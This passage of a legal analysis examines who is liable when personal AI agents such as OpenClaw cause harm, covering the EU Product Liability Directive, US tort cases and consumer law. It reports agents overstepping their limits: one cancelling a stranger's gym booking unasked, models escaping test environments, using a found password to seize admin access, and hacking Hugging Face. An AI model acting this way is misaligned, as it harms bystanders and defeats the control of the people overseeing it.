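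Their best argument is that the maintainers can prevent the harm at the least expense. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them at the least expense. The maintainers could turn approvals on by default for every new installation with one release. If they leave it to operators, thousands of people each have to find the setting, and those who know least about computers are the least likely to find it. Version 2.0 also made OpenClaw easier to install for the people one maintainer had warned against using it.

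Giving the software away does not make its design safer. The operator at least got a useful program for free, but the stranger whose appointment disappears got no benefit from it.

Another traditional justification for product liability works much less well here. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling*, a 1944 case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand, the California judge Roger Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. A volunteer project has no paying customers to share the cost, so whichever programmers the claimant could find would have to pay a judgment out of their savings. This helps explain why strict product liability usually applies only to people who supply things as a business.

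### What the European directive covers

The EU has gone a long way towards treating software authors as manufacturers. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the old rules covered software. The new directive names software as a product, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) say this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The recitals also treat a software developer as a manufacturer. They classify "mere source code" as information rather than a product, but this exception would probably not cover OpenClaw, because its users install a working program.

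A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that other law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, so the standard doesn't drop because a particular operator was an expert. They must consider foreseeable use, including some kinds of misuse, and the likely effect of other products used alongside, which for agent software would include the model. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so OpenClaw's frank documentation would not settle whether it is defective. The recitals also say that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. An agent fits that description if its personality file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file.

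The maintainers could reply that people install OpenClaw because it acts without supervision, and that an agent that stops before every command is arguably a different product. But OpenClaw already includes an approval setting, which weakens this reply because it shows that a safer default was available.

The directive is much narrower in the kinds of damage it covers. A person can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work. They can also claim for lost or corrupted data, unless they use the data for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim. The table applies these rules to harms from the cases so far and some invented ones, assuming a court has already found a defect and a manufacturer responsible for it.

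| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent cancels a patient's place in a queue for surgery, and the patient's health suffers | Yes, as personal injury |
| An agent deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes, as destroyed data |
| An agent deletes an inbox that the operator uses partly for work | No, because the recitals rule out data with any professional use |
| An agent commits Sebastian Heyneman to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs | No, because the loss is purely financial |
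| The MJ Rathbun agent attacks Scott Shambaugh's reputation | No, unless he suffered a medically recognised psychological injury |
| The Melbourne agent takes a stranger's place in a gym class | No |

The last four rows match or resemble reported incidents, and none would normally qualify. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly tells French businesses that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Injured people can still bring other claims under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it, and Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) describes renewed calls for legislation.

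The directive makes proof easier for harms that qualify. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the defendant does not disclose it. The court will also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

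These rules suit a product whose maker holds the records. The log of what happened with a self-run agent is usually on the operator's computer, but the new duty to disclose applies to the defendant. A stranger who sued only the maker would therefore need some other national rule to get the log from the operator.

The defences are narrow too. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but OpenClaw's maintainers could hardly argue that about prompt injection, which their own documentation describes. An attacker's use of the weakness does not reduce a manufacturer's liability under the directive. The operator's carelessness does not reduce it either when someone else sues, though it can reduce what the operator recovers in their own claim. A manufacturer that can still send out updates remains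 responsible for defects in them and for failing to supply necessary security fixes. No contract can remove any of this liability to the injured person.

### When and where the directive applies

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction to the directive moved the date from 9 December. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August, so the new rules would apply only to later versions that count as new products. An ordinary update does not count, but a later version might if it changed what the software does in a way that the maker's first risk assessment had not foreseen, and also created a new hazard or increased the risk.

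A directive is an instruction to governments, and an injured person generally cannot enforce it against a private defendant until the state has put it into national law. By late summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Another twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministerial draft as of 4 December, five days before the deadline.

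The national versions should be nearly identical, because states may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive except where it allows this. But small differences are appearing. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed looser wording for when proof is too difficult, though it is unclear whether that wording would survive a challenge.

### The exclusion for free and open-source software

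Article 2(2) limits how far this applies to volunteers by excluding free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The recitals explain that lawmakers did not want to hamper innovation or research. They add that contributing to such software or posting it in a public repository does not count as putting it on the market, unless done in the course of a commercial activity.

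Giving software away does not by itself exempt it from the directive. The directive also covers products that a business supplies for free, for example in a sponsorship campaign, because the supply still has an economic character. Supply becomes commercial if the provider charges for the software, or if it takes users' personal data in exchange and uses that data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The German draft adopted the same test, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

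Under the directive, a company that builds volunteers' code into a product it markets is liable for defects in that code, and the volunteers are not. This seems fair, since the company saved the cost of writing the code and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers. It would also struggle to recover what it pays from the volunteers, because they are not liable and supplied the code "as is".

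A company that substantially modifies the software and then markets it becomes a manufacturer. Januschewsky, who runs a small business and builds software, thinks anyone who forks an open-source project and supplies the result to customers as their own product should expect to be treated as one. A private operator who rewrites OpenClaw for personal use does not become a manufacturer, because the use is not commercial.

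### Five projects, from hobby to business

The directive never gives a complete definition of "commercial activity", so the boundary is easiest to see by moving a project towards it.

The directive does not cover a lone hobbyist. Steinberger was one in November 2025 if he was publishing a weekend project free of charge and earning nothing from it. The exclusion applies however many people download the program, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks liability should grow with the danger.

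Donations probably do not change that, although the directive does not mention them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, does mention them. Under its recitals, accepting donations without intending to make a profit is not a commercial activity, but donations above the cost of the software can be a sign of one. A court might well apply the same distinction under the directive. Taking donations to pay for servers looks safe, but a developer who gives early releases only to "donors" is in effect charging for them.

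A sponsored foundation is a harder case, and OpenClaw is now roughly in that position. Under the recitals, supply by a non-profit is in principle not commercial. When Steinberger joined OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would continue to support the project. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company's financial support does not by itself make a project commercial. But if a sponsor paid to make its model the default for new users, the release would look more like a promotion for the sponsor, and the foundation would be selling that placement.

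The directive covers a paid hosted version because software supplied as an online service is a product, and the host is liable for the free code it has built in. If the foundation sold hosting itself, it would be liable as a manufacturer of the hosted version, and a claimant might argue that the free download was part of the same business. Greenberg Traurig's *New German Product Liability Regime* interprets the German draft's exemption as covering only genuinely non-commercial contexts, which would help that claimant. Januschewsky also doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify, but is not certain.

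The hardest case is a maintainer employed by an AI company. An employee who sends in improvements does not turn the employer into OpenClaw's manufacturer, because contributing code is not supplying a product. But if the employee controlled the releases as part of the job, and the employer wanted the software distributed because it increased sales of its models, the claimant could argue that the company was supplying OpenClaw in the course of its own business. OpenClaw works with models from competing suppliers, which weakens that argument but doesn't defeat it. A court would want to know who pays for the maintainer's hours on the project and what the company gets in return.

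Under the directive, a foundation whose free software runs on hundreds of thousands of computers might owe nothing, while a two-person firm that sells a hosted copy to forty clients is liable for every defect in it. The argument for this outcome is that the firm chose to go into business and can buy insurance. That explains why the firm should pay, but it doesn't help the patient whose surgery the free copy cancelled.

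### Whether software is a product in American law

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, another influential summary of American common law, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Courts can extend the rules to other things if people distribute and use them in a similar way. Strict liability applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products, so an unpaid maintainer probably could not be liable, though a business giving away samples could. Australia, where the gym case happened, has a similar limit. Its consumer law counts computer software as "goods", but its rules on unsafe goods apply only to supply in trade or commerce.

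Judges have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but remarked in passing that software that fails to work might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court ruled on an algorithm that New Jersey used to estimate whether a defendant was safe to release before trial. The court held that the algorithm, which a charitable foundation had developed, was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because nobody distributed it commercially. Of these cases, *Rodgers* is the closest to the OpenClaw Foundation's situation.

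Companies have fared worse in more recent cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued the maker of a chatbot app. A federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction would suit a claim about OpenClaw's default settings, which are plainly part of its design. The parties in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

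To show a defective design under the Restatement, the claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk. An obvious candidate is requiring approval before the agent runs commands that affect outsiders. If a court decided that OpenClaw was not a product, or that its authors were not in business, the claimant could still sue for ordinary negligence. Giving the software away is not a complete defence to that claim either. Under the older Second Restatement, even someone who lends or gives away a thing they know to be dangerous must take reasonable care to warn its users, unless they have reason to think the users will realise the danger. OpenClaw's maintainers have given such warnings, so this rule would help them more than the European one does.

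An owner's liability for an agent does not rule out the supplier's. In 2024 a California court allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, which supplied hiring software. The actuary Li discusses the case in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* and writes that the court's reasoning could make both Workday and the employers using its software directly liable. Some insurance professionals nevertheless think the owner's responsibility settles the issue. Li himself writes that agents are tools and that their actions are "attributed to their owners", a principle he considers beyond serious dispute.

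### The zero-dollar refund and the "as is" licence

One OpenClaw user has already asked Steinberger to refund their tokens, the units in which model suppliers bill for use. According to Claw Times, which relied on a Business Insider story, the user spent more than eight hours setting up the agent to work on confidential board documents, and more hours correcting the results. They complained of wrong figures, invented data and internal contradictions. The user had paid nothing for OpenClaw itself, and Steinberger posted the request on X with an offer to refund that amount in full. "I felt generous," he wrote. "Rounded up to zero." He also agreed with a commenter that the user's agent had "very likely" written the request.

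A commenter objected that many jurisdictions provide remedies for damages, and Steinberger pointed to the licence. On these facts Steinberger would probably win, though the licence is only one reason. The user had paid the model supplier for the tokens and paid Steinberger nothing. The user's other losses were wasted time and unreliable business documents. The European directive excludes financial loss and work data, and American courts are generally reluctant to award tort damages for purely financial losses from a disappointing product.

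An "as is" licence is most effective against an operator who accepted it and lost money. In American sales law, those words normally remove the implied promises that goods are of ordinary quality and fit for their purpose. OpenClaw's MIT licence also disclaims liability in "contract, tort or otherwise", and a court may enforce that against such an operator. Disclaimers offer less protection against claims for physical injury. The Third Restatement does not let sellers or distributors of new products use one to defeat a valid product claim for harm to people, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury. In the EU, a manufacturer covered by the directive cannot rely on the disclaimer against an injured person.

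The licence's disclaimer has no effect against a third party, such as the member who lost a gym place. American courts have separated a maker's duties from its contracts. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a man injured when a wheel on his car collapsed could sue the manufacturer even though he had bought the car from a dealer. California extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1969. But the third party still has to show that the maintainers owed them a duty, or that strict liability applies to the maintainers.

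### What courts have said about open-source developers

The main decisions on that duty come from cryptocurrency, where people lose large sums through software that no single company controls.

In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, a company linked to the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright said that hackers had wiped the keys to bitcoin worth billions of dollars. It sued a group of developers in the English High Court, arguing that they should write a patch to restore its access. The court rejected the case in 2022, finding that it had no real prospect of success. The judge thought it unrealistic to impose such a duty on a shifting group of developers, but accepted that people who change software might owe users some duty not to harm them, for example by inserting a malicious bug. In 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed and sent the case towards trial, finding it arguable that developers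 who control a network's code owe fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty) to people who entrust property to it.

That trial never happened. In 2024 another High Court judge found that Wright's long-standing claim to have invented bitcoin was false and that he had forged documents on a grand scale. Tulip then dropped its case. The Court of Appeal's decision therefore establishes only that the question deserves a trial. Its reasoning would also have to be extended to cover OpenClaw, because the bitcoin developers allegedly controlled the one network on which everybody's coins depended, whereas an OpenClaw operator can keep an old version or install somebody else's.

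In the American case, *Risley v. Uniswap*, investors sued the company that developed Uniswap, open-source software for trading cryptocurrency without a broker, along with its founder and financial backers. The investors had bought fraudulent tokens through the software and could not identify who had issued them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York dismissed the case, writing that it "defies logic" to hold the drafter of computer code liable under securities law for a third party's misuse of the platform. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims but sent the state-law claims back to the judge, who dismissed them in March 2026.

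A federal judge in California ruled more favorably for claimants in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023). Thieves had taken about $55 million in cryptocurrency after a phishing attack on a developer of the lending software bZx, and users who lost money sued for negligence. The judge refused to dismiss their claim, finding it plausible that the people who held voting tokens in the project were partners and so shared its liabilities. But he ruled only on the pleadings, and the project took in users' money and allegedly promised to keep it safe, neither of which a volunteer does by fixing bugs in agent software.

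Maintainers would most like to cite *Risley*, but it fits their position only partly. The judge compared the claim to suing a developer of self-driving cars because somebody had used one to rob a bank. That reasoning protects OpenClaw's authors when an operator deliberately sends an agent to break into a system, but much less in the gym case, where Andrew says he never asked for a stranger's removal and the agent chose that step itself. The gym case is closer to a self-driving car running a red light, where most people would want an explanation from its designer.

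## The view that model suppliers and commercial hosts should answer

If the gym case resembles a self-driving car running a red light, the model was driving. It chose to send a request to cancel a stranger's booking, OpenClaw only passed the request on, and Andrew heard about it afterwards. The company that trained the model (Anthropic, if Willison identified the model correctly) charged for the run.

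Model suppliers usually bill by the token, so they earn a little from every step an agent takes, including harmful ones. They can also pay for the damage. Traynor's point about insuring against accidents and spreading the cost among customers applies poorly to volunteers but well to a company with millions of paying customers.

Suppliers can also prevent harm on a larger scale than anyone else. A supplier that trains its model to leave other people's bookings alone protects the people around every agent using that model, without any operator having to find a setting, while an operator who turns on approvals protects only the people around one agent. Steinberger's remark that the latest models would usually refuse supports this argument. A supplier can also withdraw an older model from its servers, whereas the maintainers can't make anyone install an update.

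Anat Lior, the law professor who argues that older legal doctrines can be applied to AI, takes a similar position in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. She thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

### The suppliers' answer

Suppliers can reply that they sell a general-purpose service and don't control what customers connect it to. Andrew chose OpenClaw, gave it access to his gym account and asked about jumping the queue. The supplier's servers receive a cancellation as a few lines of text addressed to a website, and a booking number may not show whose booking it is. A model that refused every doubtful cancellation would also stop many people from cancelling their own classes.

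This argument is good in general but weaker in the gym case. The agent told Andrew that it had tested the cancellation on the person in first place, so the model had enough information to identify the booking as someone else's.

In American law, the Third Restatement makes the seller of a component liable if the component is defective, or if the seller took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and thereby caused that product's defect. Anthropic's best-known involvement with OpenClaw was a trademark complaint, so a claimant would have to show that its model was defective. OpenAI is more exposed to liability under the second test, because it employs Steinberger and has promised to support the project.

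A newer, better-behaved model would be useful evidence of a defect in the old one if the claimant could show that the supplier had the newer model before the accident but kept selling the old one. American courts generally don't let a claimant prove a defect by pointing to improvements that the maker introduced after the accident.

### What the suppliers' contracts do

Suppliers also rely on their terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect from 8 October 2025, makes the customer responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything the service does on the customer's behalf. It offers the service "as is" and limits Anthropic's total liability to the customer to $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120, even if the agent had deleted a decade of photographs. The customer must also reimburse Anthropic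 for claims that arise from the customer's use.

The cap doesn't bind a stranger, and neither does the disclaimer in OpenClaw's licence. The indemnity matters more here, because a supplier that lost to the gym member could try to recover the money from Andrew. It might fail, because Andrew might be unable to pay and American courts are often reluctant to make a customer cover a company's own negligence unless the contract is very clear. The terms also state that some jurisdictions don't allow parts of the disclaimer.

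Many OpenClaw operators have a different contract. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to individual Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to the API, which customers access with a key and usually pay for by usage. The consumer terms forbid automated access except through an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it. A hobbyist who uses a key to follow that rule therefore accepts terms meant mainly for businesses. In an older version of the commercial terms, archived in April 2024, Anthropic left customers to judge whether the model's output suited their intended use and when a human should review it.

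In April 2026 Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover use through OpenClaw and similar tools, citing strain on its capacity. A speaker quoted in Briefly's *Understanding AI Liability* suspects that suppliers are really afraid of being the first whose agent seriously hurts someone. That is speculation, and the rule would be an odd way to avoid liability, because a customer with an API key can run the same agent on the same model. The restriction could even hurt a supplier in court. To enforce it, the supplier has to recognise outside agent software, which makes it harder to claim it didn't know what customers had connected to the model.

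### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic is less confident about its contracts when it addresses investors. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (September 2026) described a prospectus, not yet public, in which the company warned of claims from customers and users over agents that go rogue. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic warned that its liability caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" for such claims. It also considered the law unsettled on whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and on whether AI systems would be treated like online platforms. American law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, but that protection is a poor fit for text written by the company's own model.

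Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, the company anticipates claims including product liability, negligence, consumer protection and failure to warn.

Anthropic's risk disclosures show that one large supplier doesn't think "the customer is responsible for all Actions" settles the question. They aren't an admission of liability, because lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus so that shareholders can't complain later, and Anthropic's risk factors fill more than 90 pages. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, also left the question open. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and pointed to the developers or users who instruct them, Free Press Journal reports, but he also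 asked whether an innocent user should answer for a result nobody foresaw.

### What each kind of company controls

"The AI company" can mean several different businesses, and the case for liability is much better against some of them than others.

| Business | What it controls | What it can do after a harmful run |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a model through an API | Training, refusals, monitoring, who may have an account | Change or withdraw the model, suspend the customer |
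| Releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for download | Training and testing before release | Publish a better version, which nobody has to install |
| Sells a hosted agent | The server, preset permissions, approvals and logs, often the choice of model | Stop the agent, change the settings for every customer, hand over the logs |
| Supplies a hardened version of the agent software | The sandbox and its rules | Issue an update, which customers may ignore if they run it themselves |

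This view is easiest to defend for hosted agents. The host charges for the agent and has often chosen its permissions. It also knows who its customers are and probably has a record of what happened. If it switched approvals off to make the product more appealing, it can hardly blame a customer who never saw the setting.

Commercial hosts differ in how much they provide, though. Tencent's cloud business rents out servers with OpenClaw preinstalled, and a customer who then configures everything is still much like an operator with a computer at home. Z.ai, which makes the GLM family of models, packages OpenClaw with its own models. A company that does this can't blame a separate model supplier for the agent's judgment.

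In March 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia released NemoClaw, free software that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, with rules about which files and network addresses the agent can reach. A sandbox that allowed access to the gym's website would probably have let the cancellation through, unless somebody had written a rule to stop it.

It would be perverse if Nvidia ended up more liable than a company that distributed OpenClaw with no protection. American law partly avoids that result. Someone who takes on protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, but usually only if they made the danger worse or people relied on that protection. An imperfect sandbox rarely makes an agent more dangerous than no sandbox. Reliance is a bigger risk for a company that advertises its version as safe, because an operator might connect a bank account they would otherwise have kept away from the agent.

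### Strict liability or liability for carelessness

People who want suppliers to pay disagree about whether a claimant should have to prove that the supplier was careless. Suppose a model handles ten million bookings a year, and one in every 10,000 costs a stranger $100, for a total of $100,000 a year. Extra training would halve that harm but cost $60,000 a year, which is $10,000 more than it would save. A supplier that skipped the training could argue that it wasn't careless, so claimants who had to prove carelessness might recover nothing. If they didn't have to prove it, the supplier could owe them the full $100,000.

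A common economic test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Here the supplier would spend $60,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm, so skipping the training is not negligent. The supplier therefore owes nothing under a negligence rule, and the strangers bear the whole $100,000 loss. Strict liability would make the supplier pay for that loss, but it would still skip the training, because training plus the remaining damages would cost $110,000. The model is equally safe under both rules, but strict liability compensates the strangers and makes the price of running agents reflect the damage they do.

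Now suppose the training costs only $40,000. Skipping it would be negligent, but the claimant would have to prove the training's cost and effectiveness using information that the supplier holds. Strict liability gives the supplier a reason to work these out itself. That is a better argument for strict liability than the idea that companies don't respond to negligence law at all.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the industry's norms are still forming. Calo expects negligence law to improve safety anyway, as it has in computer security.

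Lior thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light. This doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), traditionally applies when that kind of accident normally happens only through negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. With a self-run agent, the control requirement is a problem for claims against the model supplier or host, because the operator supplied the tools, the access and the instructions. The inference would work better against a company that sells the whole agent.

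A claimant may not need it if the supplier had seen similar behaviour before. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, after an error left the tests connected to the internet. Almazora recounts that an early version of one model found a saved password and used it to make itself administrator of an outsider's computer system. A supplier with such results would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a customer's agent misusing access to do something far less serious, such as cancelling a gym class.

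### Dividing the blame for the gym booking

Suppose the cancelled place was worth $10,000, perhaps because it was on a course that led to a job, and a court found every party in the table negligent and had to divide the blame among them. The percentages are illustrative, and no court has set any like them.

| Party | Assumed share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the booking software | 40% | $4,000 |
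| Anthropic | 25% | $2,500 |
| Andrew | 20% | $2,000 |
| The gym | 10% | $1,000 |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | 5% | $500 |

The booking supplier has the largest share of the blame because the check it left out would have stopped the cancellation every time. Anthropic has a share because the model chose to run a live test on a stranger, and Andrew has one because of his second request. Anthropic's share should rise if it had already received complaints about the same behaviour, and most of the blame would move to Andrew if he had ordered the stranger's removal.

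How much the member collects also depends on who covers the shares of defendants who can't pay or can't be found. Suppose Andrew is broke and nobody can identify the responsible maintainers. If each defendant owes only its own share, the member gets $7,500. If liability is joint and several, the member can demand all $10,000 from any one defendant, and would sensibly choose Anthropic. Anthropic could then recover $5,000 from the gym and the booking supplier, which would leave it paying $5,000, twice its own share.

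Jurisdictions differ on whether a defendant can be made to pay for the whole loss or only its share, sometimes according to the type of loss. The Australian state of Victoria generally divides liability for financial losses from negligence by share of fault, but not liability for personal injury. California keeps joint liability for economic losses and divides liability for harms such as pain and distress. Joint liability is good for victims, but it makes a rich defendant with a small share of the fault the obvious one to sue. Suppliers therefore have reason to fear it even if they are confident a court would put most of the blame on others.

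### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent case over rogue agents so far concerns a supplier's responsibility for its own agents, not its customers'. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. His complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), puts the number of agents at about 700 and relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta is seeking court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of profits.

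OpenAI trained those models, set their tasks, built the sandbox and ran the agents. It was both the supplier and the operator, with no customer to share the blame. A victory for California would therefore do little to establish what Anthropic owes a gym member in Melbourne.

The evidence could still be useful in other cases. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but a claimant suing any of those labs could quote it as evidence that they all knew about the danger.

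### Several suppliers, or none

When an operator switches models, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, a supplier's role can be hard to judge. One company's model might research a person, another's draft an article, and a third's publish it. The first company would see only a search for public information, which is harmless by itself.

When an agent switches from one company's model to another's, the software normally sends the earlier conversation with each new request. The third company may therefore receive the research and the draft as well as the order to publish, unless the operator or the software has trimmed the history or divided the work between separate sessions. The first company can't see what comes later. It seems reasonable to judge each supplier by what its model received, which usually leaves the last one with the weakest defense.

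A claimant also has to show whose model took the harmful step. If the log is missing, the claimant might be able to rely on *Summers v. Tice* (1948). In that case, two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who couldn't prove which of them had hit him. California's highest court made each hunter disprove his own responsibility. But the ruling depended on both hunters having been careless, so a claimant couldn't use it against three suppliers merely because the operator had accounts with all of them.

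When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the supplier can't see or log what it does, earns nothing from the run and can't cut the operator off. The operator may also have retrained the model to stop it refusing requests. A claimant could still argue that the weights were unsafe on release, but would have to show that the operator's changes hadn't caused the harm. Axios raises an intermediate case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model that a cloud company hosts. The cloud company didn't train the model, but it charges for running it and can stop doing so.

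If courts made only API suppliers pay damages, suppliers would raise prices and some operators would switch to free models on their own machines. Careless operators would gain the most from switching, since no supplier could suspend their accounts. Their victims would then have little choice but to sue the operator.

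## The view that consumer, payment and data law already covers these agents

Personal agents mostly do ordinary things, such as buying goods, signing up for services, answering messages and storing information about people. Legislatures regulated all of these activities long before AI models could do them, and most of the rules don't name a particular technology. Supporters of this view therefore think a victim can often rely on an existing rule, and they see little need to extend accident law or wait for new statutes.

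Courts and tribunals have applied existing law to new machines before. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), England's Court of Appeal found a contract between a driver and a car park that had a ticket machine but no attendant at its entrance. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" when the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

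Some regulators agree. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for online shops. He also said that audit trails show what happened.

These laws can be easier to use than negligence law. A buyer of faulty software usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, and a bank customer has a right to a refund when a thief empties the account. Authorities can enforce some of the rules, which helps when each victim has lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. But most of the rules bind businesses, and a typical OpenClaw operator is a private person using software from volunteers.

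### Contracts for software and services

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) gives consumers remedies when software or an online service falls short of what the supplier promised or what people can reasonably expect. Those expectations include security, and the supplier must provide security updates. A consumer can demand a fix and, if that fails, demand a lower price or end the contract.

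The directive applies only if the supplier is a trader, meaning someone acting in the course of a business or profession. The consumer must also either pay a price or provide personal data that the trader uses for more than supplying the product and complying with the law. Free and open-source software is excluded when the consumer pays nothing and the trader uses any personal data only to improve the software in the ways that the Product Liability Directive also allows. An OpenClaw operator therefore has no claim under the directive against an unpaid maintainer, because the maintainer isn't a trader and the exclusion would normally apply even if they were.

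The same operator does have rights against a company that sells a hosted OpenClaw agent, and against a model supplier that sells a subscription. To avoid liability for lacking a feature people would expect, the company has to tell the consumer specifically that the product lacks it, and the consumer has to accept that expressly and separately. Mentioning the weakness somewhere in the terms isn't enough. A host that switched approvals off would need something like a separate box for the customer to tick.

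These remedies concern the product and its price. If a hosted agent deletes a decade of a customer's photographs, the directive helps the customer get the subscription money back but leaves compensation for the photographs to national law.

Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 also generally applies only when a consumer pays a trader, with one exception. If digital content from a trader damages the consumer's device or other files, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or pay compensation even if the content was free. A company that gave away a trial version of an agent could therefore owe money for the photographs, but a hobbyist who published the same program would not, because a hobbyist is not a trader.

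American sales law implies a promise of ordinary quality only when a merchant sells goods, and a free download is hard to call a sale. Australia's consumer guarantees and its rules on unsafe goods apply only to supply in trade or commerce.

Strangers get little from any of this, because they have no contract with the host or the model supplier. The member who lost a place in the Melbourne gym class is a partial exception, since they were presumably a customer of the gym. Australian consumer law requires a business to provide services with due care and skill, and a booking system that lets one member delete another's place arguably falls short. The member could make that claim without finding out who sent the cancellation or which model generated it, but the compensation would probably be the price of one class.

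Consumer law also relies on buyers reading what shops tell them. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online shops to state the total price, the contract's duration and the terms for ending it before a customer buys (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). When an agent does the shopping, it receives this notice and may never pass it on to the user. Tamim (2025), in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*, summarises law professor Christoph Busch's argument that legislators have to adapt consumer law for purchases made by machines. This is a fair criticism of the disclosure rules, but it applies much less to rules on refunds and faulty products, which work the same way whoever read the notice.

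### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

The FTC has applied the unfairness test in a case much like that of an agent with a saved card. In the early 2010s, children playing free games on tablets ran up charges on their parents' Amazon accounts. The parents had set up the accounts but hadn't agreed to the individual purchases. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing them without their informed consent, and Amazon later agreed to a refund programme covering more than $70 million. The FTC could make a similar argument against a company that sells an agent and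 lets it spend a customer's money without asking.

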